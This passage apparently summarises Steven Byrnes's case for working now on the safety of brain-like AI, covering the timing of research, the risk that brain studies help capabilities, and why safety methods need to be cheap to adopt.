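Byrnes puts most of his effort into working out how to make brain-like AI safe before it exists. If the new AI stays obscure until shortly before it becomes superhuman, researchers who start then won't have enough time. They would need to develop methods for giving it safe motives and plans for testing it in isolation while the field still looked irrelevant. He thinks they can begin now because they can study the brain, the one working example of such an algorithm.

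Safety research requires no power over anyone and works best before someone discovers how to build such an AI. Unlike compute thresholds, it doesn't get weaker if training turns out to take less compute. But nobody can test a safety method on an AI that doesn't exist, and researchers who study the brain closely enough to predict how such an AI would behave might also help others build it. Byrnes insists that inventing the new kind of AI is part of the problem, so he has to study how the brain's motives work without supplying the learning algorithm.

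A safety method would also need to be easy to use. If it added years of work, careful developers would fall behind careless ones. If it were a short addition to the same program, people who copied the algorithm might copy the safety method too. That would protect against accidents by thousands of groups that no regulator could find, though it wouldn't stop anyone who removed the method on purpose.
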